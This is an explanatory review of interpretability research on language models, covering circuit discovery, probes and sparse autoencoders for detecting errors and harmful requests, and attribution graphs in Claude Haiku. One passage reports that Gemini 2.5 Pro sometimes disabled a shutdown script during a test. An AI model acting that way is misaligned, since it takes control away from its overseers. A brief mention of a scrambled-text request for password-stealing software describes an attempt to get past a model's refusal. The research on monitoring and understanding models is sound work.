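A different simplification gave the opposite error. When the researchers forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model behaved like the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. This error is more worrying for safety because it makes a model look more reliable than it is.

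The gap also appeared in larger transformers trained on Java code, where the simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code, where agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages.

One likely cause is that the dimensions that vary most are not always the ones that matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping two dimensions was enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. If a model needs the hard feature only for unfamiliar inputs, a test on familiar data won't show that the feature is missing.

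### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers who explain a behaviour usually look for one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the usual tests identify only one. The researchers used a network small enough to check every possibility, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether only the first is true or only the second is.

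They found 85 subnetworks that gave the right answer every time. On average, each had about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates that were consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might hold their intermediate results. To check a match, they swapped activations between inputs and compared the effect with the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly in these tests, and there were 159 ways to map them onto it.

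Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate from these networks to a language model.

However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from GPT-2 small. The researchers searched the model for subnetworks that could do the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of these subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Only 11 connections appeared in the results of all 20 searches.

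Their mathematical argument for why this happens treats the model's preference for the right name as approximately a sum of contributions from its connections:

preference ≈ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*

The answer is right as long as the total is above zero. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of connections, and even 30 connections have more than a billion. Many of those subsets have nearly the same total, so a large model should have many circuits that give the same answers.

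These results probably overstate how arbitrary circuits are. The search rewarded a subnetwork only for ranking the right name above the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and rewarded subnetworks for matching all the model's output probabilities, the smallest overlap between any two circuits was 34%, compared with 6% when only the name counted. The two subnetworks that share 96 connections also don't serve as backups for each other in the full model. Removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, even though more than 90% of the other's connections remained.

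The same study shows why removing parts one at a time can mislead. Three connections alone gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

### Circuits found with different prompts

Differences between circuits don't always reflect differences in how the model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a sequence, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. Circuits found with rare and common tokens looked different, yet they worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers applied the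 same tests to small transformers trained to use two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

Changing the sentence itself can have a larger effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports on 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group had almost nothing in common with those for the other. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that circuits for the indirect-object task cluster by prompt format.

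Some circuits are more stable. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text, including one with 7 billion parameters. On one of its tasks, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by about 75%. Circuits found from two halves of the original data overlapped by only 65–70%, so the rewording had no more effect than drawing a new sample. For the indirect-object task, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders and found largely the same heads as Wang and colleagues.

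Much of this disagreement seems to come from the level of detail at which circuits are described. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, are consistent across prompts for one task. But they overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks, and removing one harms performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of the neurons recur from one prompt to another. A coarse explanation is therefore more likely to hold for a new prompt, but it gives less information about what the model will do with that prompt.

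Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Their XOR network has only four basic inputs, so every explanation that passes the tests makes the same predictions. A language model has untested inputs, and explanations that make the same predictions on every tested prompt may make different ones on the rest, as the counting and nesting rules did for brackets.

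### Explanations of untrained networks

Some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance.

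The paper reproduces this with BERT, a language model, using randomly set weights. The untrained network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and many patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction for the number of comparisons should remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also did better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. The probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to use it.

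Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and causal tests to match algorithms to random networks. The evidence for the indirect-object circuit is stronger, because GPT-2 small does perform the task and the circuit helped predict when the model would fail. The main weakness is that other circuits may fit equally well.

As a remedy, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer and for which inputs, then run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty versions are enough for a basic test, because the trained network would have only a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of outscoring all of them by luck. Researchers would also report how much the explanation changes with different data or settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability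 as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that they seldom do this for circuits. Much of this takes little computation, even for large models.

Comparison with random networks cannot distinguish between several circuits that all work in the trained network. For that, the paper recommends using a wider variety of interventions and, if several explanations still fit, reporting all of them. It also considers preferring the simplest explanation, but two can be equally simple. Asking only some of the original questions doesn't help either, because an explanation that answers all of them also answers any subset. An explanation meant to predict behaviour on new kinds of input has to be tested on those inputs.

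### Looking for the same circuit in another model

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads had a large direct effect on the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name, so the mechanism may be more complicated. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that found consistent indirect-object circuits across model sizes in the Pythia family.

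Whether two models have "the same" circuit depends on what has to match. Trott distinguishes five possibilities: what the parts do, where they are, when they form in training, how they connect to other parts, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. A claim that some head copies names, and that heads in earlier layers steer it, could hold in another model, but there is no reason to expect that of a claim about head 9 in layer 9, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

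Trott's measurements of previous-token heads in the Pythia models support this distinction. The heads varied in position, but their attention to the previous token grew similarly during training, with an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more strongly.

All these models share a design and training data, and the heads do one of the simplest jobs in a transformer, so this is close to the easiest case. A developer might learn from small models which kinds of head to look for in a larger one, but would still have to locate those heads and test what they do there.

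## Detecting errors and harmful requests from activations on unfamiliar data

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's errors without explaining most of how it works. Huang and colleagues did this mainly with Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small. Without tracing its attention heads, they identified one or two intermediate results that the model computes for each task, found where it stores them, and used them to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar prompts would be right.

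In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a similar-sounding problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Its interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, did worse on unfamiliar data than a plain linear probe.

### Transplanting an intermediate result

One of Huang and colleagues' five tasks is a version of the indirect-object task. A typical prompt reads "Then, Anna and Tom were working at the office. Tom decided to give a book to", with an instruction to output the name that doesn't repeat. A simple algorithm can do this with one intermediate result:

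names → position of the unrepeated name (first or second) → that name

To find where Llama stores the position, the researchers took pairs of prompts that it answered correctly and copied part of its activations from one prompt into the other. Suppose the right answer is the second name in the prompt they copy from and the first name in the prompt they copy into. If the copied part holds the position, the model should switch its answer from the first name to the second. A search procedure adjusts which part to copy until the answers change as the algorithm implies. For this task, they settled on 256 dimensions of the activations in layers 9 to 12, at the second "Tom".

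They call their main method counterfactual simulation. To apply it to a prompt with unfamiliar names, such as those of the ancient Chinese poets Li Bai and Du Fu, they do the following:

1. Run the model and note whether it answers with the first name or the second.
2. Copy the 256 numbers from this run into a familiar prompt, such as the one about Anna and Tom.
3. Check whether the model now gives the name in the same position in the familiar prompt.
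4. Repeat this with *k* familiar prompts and calculate the score.

score = number of matching answers / *k*

If the model answered "Li Bai" because it identified the first name as the unrepeated one, the transplanted numbers should make it answer "Anna". If it reached "Li Bai" in some other way, the transplant will often give a different result, and the method predicts that "Li Bai" is wrong. Using many familiar prompts averages out the effects of their other content.

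Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read "first" or "second" from the same 256 numbers. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's probability for the more likely position. If the score is 99%, the method predicts a correct answer, whichever position that is. A score of 55% means the model has probably not computed the position clearly, so the method predicts an error. Neither method needs examples of the model's mistakes, which are hard to collect when a model is usually right.

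### Scores on familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two simpler ones. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. The other is an ordinary probe, trained on right and wrong answers, that reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, and 0.5 again means guessing. Each cell gives the score on familiar prompts, then on changed ones. Where the researchers tried several versions of a method, the table shows the best.

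| Task | Change to the prompts | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the unrepeated name | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Say whether a price is in a range | Different currency sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Name a city's country | Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
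| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Extra option saying "The correct answer is A" | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Follow an instruction not to recognise Harry Potter | Longer passages from the books | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes tested, and on average it scored about 14% better than earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts, where an ordinary probe often did just as well.

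The city task shows how the advantage depends on the size of the change. The model sees two cities with their countries and has to name the country of a third. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

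Value probing was much less reliable. On Chinese names it did worse than the model's confidence, even though it uses the same 256 numbers as the transplant. This may be because a linear classifier can assign high confidence to activations far from any it saw in training.

To see how much the location matters, Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the activations that hold the intermediate result. With Chinese names, this raised its score from 0.61 to 0.81. But when they rewrote the name task as a question about a story, a probe on the remaining activations scored higher (0.75 versus 0.67). For the exam questions and Harry Potter, the intermediate result is at the last token, so the two probes were almost the same. Knowing the location therefore helped in some cases, but much of the improvement came from the transplant.

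A strong causal effect also did not guarantee good predictions. Swapping some activations in early layers changed the answer, but those activations predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes them correctly even when its answer is wrong. In the bracket models, some heads predicted which rule the model would follow without causing it to follow that rule.

### What the transplant adds to simply checking the answer

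In the name task, a few lines of ordinary code can find the repeated name and check the model's answer. Similar code can check prices, and a list of cities would be enough to check the country task. Finding these errors doesn't require counterfactual simulation. The tasks are useful because the researchers know every right answer and can measure how well the method works.

The exam questions are closer to a realistic use, since they cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law and few people could check all the answers. The researchers don't know how the model solves these problems, only that it seems to choose the position of an option and then output the corresponding letter. With the misleading extra option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for confidence, which requires no analysis of the model's internals.

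The method also takes more computation because every prediction requires *k* further runs of the model, so Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model. On an older model with 13 billion parameters, the method scored 0.88 on familiar city prompts, compared with 0.65 for confidence.

The researchers looked for changes that left the task the same and shouldn't matter to a correct algorithm, but made the model less accurate. This is a fair test of whether the model still uses an algorithm that people have already identified. It doesn't cover a new kind of request for which nobody knows what the model should compute.

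### Looking for harmful intent with sparse autoencoders

A plain linear probe flags a harmful request by calculating a weighted sum of the activations:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

The probe may use thousands of weights, and it is hard to tell what they respond to. If the harmful requests in its training data are short and blunt, it might learn to detect short, blunt requests and miss a harmful one that is long and polite. A sparse probe built on an SAE uses only a few of the SAE's features, and a person can inspect each of them. Google DeepMind's team therefore expected it to work better on unfamiliar data. The team later wrote that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false".

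*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) describes experiments with probes trained to detect harmful intent, using a chat model from Google's Gemma 2 family. The team tested the probes on familiar and unfamiliar sets of requests. Plain linear probes were nearly perfect on both. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on new requests of the familiar kind, but clearly worse than plain probes on the unfamiliar ones.

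Part of the problem was that the SAE had learned its features from general text. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on how many activations it could use. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the rest of the gap remained because the SAE had discarded information the probe needed.

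In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes much more widely, on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which SAE features might help: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes were best on some individual datasets. But when the researchers selected a method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods they could choose from did not consistently improve results.

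The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed this in 2025 by training SAEs with different starting weights on the same data from the same part of Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, but two such SAEs shared only about 30% of them. The overlap varied with the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

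Despite this, SAE features could still be useful for prediction, since two different sets of features might lead to the same forecasts. But any explanation that depends on one particular feature is weaker, because another SAE trained on the same data might not contain that feature. There is a similar problem in GPT-2 small, where many circuits can do the indirect-object task.

### A position with two values, and an intention without a definition

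The name task has a known algorithm, in which the position can only be "first" or "second". The algorithm determines exactly what the model should answer if someone changes the position, so researchers can check whether they have found the right part of the activations before they use it to predict anything.

No similar algorithm exists for harmful intent. A request for someone's home address might come from a stalker or a florist. Researchers can't list the intermediate results a model should compute to tell them apart, so they can't check whether a set of features captures the whole concept. SAE features for "weapons" and "fraud" may respond to what their names suggest but miss a new kind of harmful request. A plain probe can use any signal that distinguishes the examples, whether or not anyone has named it as a feature.

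Huang and colleagues' scores fit this explanation. On the names and prices tasks, where people know the algorithm, counterfactual simulation beat the model's confidence by about 0.23 on the changed prompts in the table. On the exam questions, where people know only part of it, the advantage was 0.04. The Harry Potter task is the closest to detecting harmful requests, because the intermediate result is whether the model should refuse. On it, confidence did better by 0.07 on longer passages, but counterfactual simulation did better by 0.03 on rephrased prompts.

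But the two projects also used different tools. Huang and colleagues searched for the relevant part of the activations separately for each task, guided by what the answer should become after a swap. An SAE learns its features without any information about what they will later be used to detect. The results therefore don't show that causal methods beat SAEs in general, or that ordinary probes are always reliable on new data. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.63 when only the currency sign changed.

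A fairer comparison would run both approaches on the same harmful requests. Someone would first have to propose an algorithm for recognising harm that is specific enough to test, perhaps for a narrow category such as requests for a particular chemical. If counterfactual simulation then detected disguised requests that a plain probe missed, that would be good evidence that the explanation helps with detection. For now, a plain probe is the better choice for detecting harmful intent when a developer has suitable training examples.

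### DeepMind's turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

Partly because of the SAE results, Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, a change it announced in December 2025. It said it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge its work by measurable progress on tasks that stand in for those problems.

The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations with a limited number of active features. Looking back, the team found it unclear what these improvements meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what slightly less error would allow people to do. The team got a clearer answer within one project by trying to detect harmful requests.

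It also gave broader reasons for the change. Explaining a network completely still seemed far out of reach, partly because models can compensate when researchers switch off a component, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Newer models reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, and most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour. These models had also begun to show behaviour that safety researchers wanted to study directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

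One of the team's examples is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems in a computer terminal. The model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, rather than driven by self-preservation. The researchers predicted that a clearer instruction would remove the behaviour. When they told the model that shutdown came first, it always complied.

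That prediction about changed prompts succeeded without access to activations. Cases like this are why the Google DeepMind team advises starting with simple methods, as it finds that researchers tend to prefer elaborate techniques that may add nothing. The team also asks for stronger justification when a project uses a model as small and old as GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not carry over to current models.

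The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model recognises a person or place. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team advises collecting examples and building a tool for that purpose. This advice fits the evidence on harmful intent well, but a developer can't collect examples of a failure that nobody has imagined.

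Some researchers think the team's view is too narrow. One commenter argued that the most important scientific discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody could have predicted their uses. The team partly agrees. It says that its members disagree about how much basic research to do, and that some of the field should continue with it. Its argument is about where one more researcher would probably be most useful.

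### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers went wrong when they began to study sparse autoencoders instead of the networks themselves. He thinks most individual neurons already make sense.

Researchers built SAEs mainly because of superposition, and Cammarata helped establish the evidence for it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that a signal for cars in an image classifier seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads this combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same pattern.

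He attributes most of the apparent confusion to two other causes. One is the flawed design of early networks. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and Olah found the cars and dogs, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% were easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to every kind of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds.

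Cammarata calls the other cause recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that starts by responding to one thing gradually comes to respond to related things too. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to unrelated things.

He also reports preliminary results for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. His team counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He says that models with trillions of parameters give similar results to Qwen3-32B.

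These figures depend on how researchers decide whether a neuron has one function or several, and on whether they count weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* may respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against treating the percentages as precise.

If he is right, neurons would avoid one weakness of SAEs. Two SAEs may have largely different features, but a trained model has a fixed set of neurons, so two research teams can study the same ones. Researchers would also keep any information that an SAE discards. But the DeepMind team's plain probe already had access to the original activations, and neuron descriptions would still have to outperform such a probe on unfamiliar requests.

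### When a neuron fires, and what the model does

Even if a neuron is always correctly described as firing on requests about explosives, that description isn't enough to predict whether the model will refuse them. Refusal depends on how later layers use the neuron's output and what thousands of other neurons contribute. An identical neuron could lead to a refusal in one model and a helpful answer in another.

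Even the neuron's firing may be hard to predict on unusual text. The label "responds to the letters iy" would have been accurate early in training, but later it would not have covered the neuron's response to "do it yourself". Recursive generalization explains why a neuron has these additional uses, but researchers have to know about them before they can predict when it will fire.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 14 November 2026) raises a related criticism in response to Cammarata's essay and a companion article from Goodfire. The Goodfire article argues that neurons are already sparse, since removing the weakest 92% of their activations in one type of model increased its average prediction error by only 2.9%. It also reports that automatically written descriptions can predict when neurons fire.

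testingthewaters welcomes the work but asks what text Goodfire used, since an explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail on unfamiliar ones. The post suggests trying random words, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, attempts to get around safeguards, and strange tokens known to make models behave oddly. It also proposes a simple standard: the explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than they could learn by reading the prompt.

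The demand is reasonable, partly because averages can hide rare failures, as they did for the indirect-object circuit. So we can't tell from the 2.9% figure whether the discarded activations matter in the cases safety researchers care about.

The experiment with edited prompts comes close to applying this standard. Anthropic gave some of the AI agents an SAE and others one of two tools that describe activations in words, but none of these tools gave the agents an advantage. Training models on many examples of how edits changed their behaviour did help, and the improvement carried over to settings left out of the training. None of the three tools was a set of neuron descriptions like Goodfire's, so the result doesn't refute Cammarata's claims. But it shows that a tool can give people plausible descriptions of a model's activations without improving their predictions.

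### A competition to predict which correct answers are fragile

A competition launched in July 2026 applies a similar test to models that solve olympiad-level mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. The models come from the best entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a separate contest for AI systems.

Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They predict whether the model will still get the right answer after the change. A model counts as fragile if it fails on most of the changed versions and as robust otherwise. The organisers leave out cases where the results are not clear-cut.

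To create the changed versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program. For a geometry problem, the organisers can then choose new side lengths and calculate the answer automatically. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or typing errors, or put the same mathematics in a different setting. In some versions, they remove a necessary fact to test whether the model identifies the problem as unsolvable.

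In the organisers' early examples, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these examples to show that the method could expose weaknesses, so the figures don't indicate how often the models fail overall.

The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page describes a planned split of 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With at least eight models, that gives about 240 test cases. The page also describes a separate track for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because training SAEs for the largest models takes too much computation for many teams.

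Štefánik and colleagues published scores for two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe that reads the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 percentage points. A classifier that uses signs of the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69% of the time, give or take about 10 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe's score is only weak evidence that it had learned anything useful.

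A successful entry would not necessarily show that mechanistic explanations predict better than other methods, because entrants may use output probabilities and other black-box signals as well as activations. The rules published in May 2026 also don't clearly forbid a program from rewording the problem several times, running the model on each version and checking whether its answers agree. An interpretability method would need to beat that approach with a similar amount of computation.

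Small differences between entries may also be due to chance. A method with 69% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the 240 cases were independent, but they share only 30 problems, so the real margin is probably larger. The organisers planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026, before a workshop on 11 December where selected teams would present their methods.

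## Tracing single answers in Claude models, and a predicted counting error

Entrants in the mathematics competition only have to predict whether an answer will survive a change to the problem. Researchers at Anthropic have attempted the more detailed task of tracing the steps that lead a model to one particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

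### How to build an attribution graph

Such a trace is called an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced one output token and how those features influenced one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

The researchers first build a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder replaces part of the model's computation, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

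The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add error terms to make up the difference:

Haiku's MLP output = contributions of active features + error term

They also copy Haiku's attention patterns on that prompt and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

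influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences. The researchers remove whatever affects the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the graph's features and other nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group features with similar meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost groups of features in Haiku itself and check whether other features and the output change as the graph implies.

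### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, the model works out the state first. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and together these promote "Austin". The other route is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised link between the two cities.

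When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the ones for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

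This is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step. But the researchers predicted the effect of altering the model. They have to run the unaltered model on a prompt before they can draw the graph, so by then they already have its answer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

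The replacement model leaves a good deal unexplained. It reconstructed Haiku's MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. Without error terms to correct them, these errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the model got right but with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement model chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

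Error terms fill this gap without explaining it. In one test, a user wrote in scrambled capital letters to ask for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The method failed on the kind of unusual prompt where a prediction would be most useful.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph attributes this to features that respond to the letter B in the question. It doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on the attention patterns.

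A graph for one prompt also can't be assumed to hold for others. Its error terms and attention patterns are specific to that prompt, and a new prompt may activate different features even when the output is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They can calculate prompt-independent connections between features, but many of these link features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. They got much clearer results when they restricted the analysis to a narrow subject, such as adding two-digit numbers.

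Lindsey and colleagues therefore call their examples "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They add that finding no sign of danger in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed the important computation.

### Invented answers about unfamiliar names

One of the mechanisms traced in Haiku suggests a general prediction. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku says it can't find a record of him, but it answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. The graphs suggest that features for being unable to answer are active by default whenever Haiku replies as an assistant, and that features for familiar names and known answers suppress them.

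If this is right, Haiku should be most likely to invent something when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. One of its mistakes fits this: when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said it couldn't name any. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer. Boosting them for Batson made it invent a paper.

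Boosting the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions that did work required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They selected features that distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs, then checked them on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were active more often. This tests whether the model recognises new names, but not whether it makes something up about them. On 100 questions about unknown names, boosting one of the features for unknown names made the smaller model refuse almost every time.

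*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) later tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on questions about famous, obscure and invented people and places. A simple measure of the models' activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly before the models began to answer, with scores of 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the models refused only twice. Predictions of refusal based on this familiarity signal would nearly always have been wrong, because these models hardly ever act on it.

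Familiarity was also a poor guide to whether an answer about a famous athlete was true. The largest model's answers were completely right for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes by a strict standard. A probe distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.93, but the results were inconsistent across models. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed scored up to 0.87 and needs no access to activations.

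The mechanism did better in Gemma-4-12B, which does refuse. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), the model declined to answer questions about seven of the 42 famous athletes, and a measure of familiarity picked these out with a score of 0.955. For obscure and invented athletes the score was only about 0.6, so something else must determine which of those questions the model refuses. Steering the model towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known names to 100%, and steering it the other way reduced refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Changing the signal can therefore control whether the model refuses, even though the signal doesn't account for most of the differences in which questions it refuses.

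Whether a model invents an answer also seems to depend on the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports tests using made-up names and 15 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a person plays. For some kinds, a model can get from any name to an answer with roughly the same linear calculation, which gives a plausible answer even for someone who doesn't exist. In four models, the better a linear calculation fit a kind of fact, the more often the model invented an answer instead of refusing, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Every name was unknown to the models, so familiarity alone could not explain the differences between kinds of fact.

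So the known-entity mechanism points to a risk with questions that pair a familiar name with an obscure fact. It doesn't show how often a model will invent answers to them. A tester could also write such questions without looking inside the model.

### How Haiku counts the characters in a line

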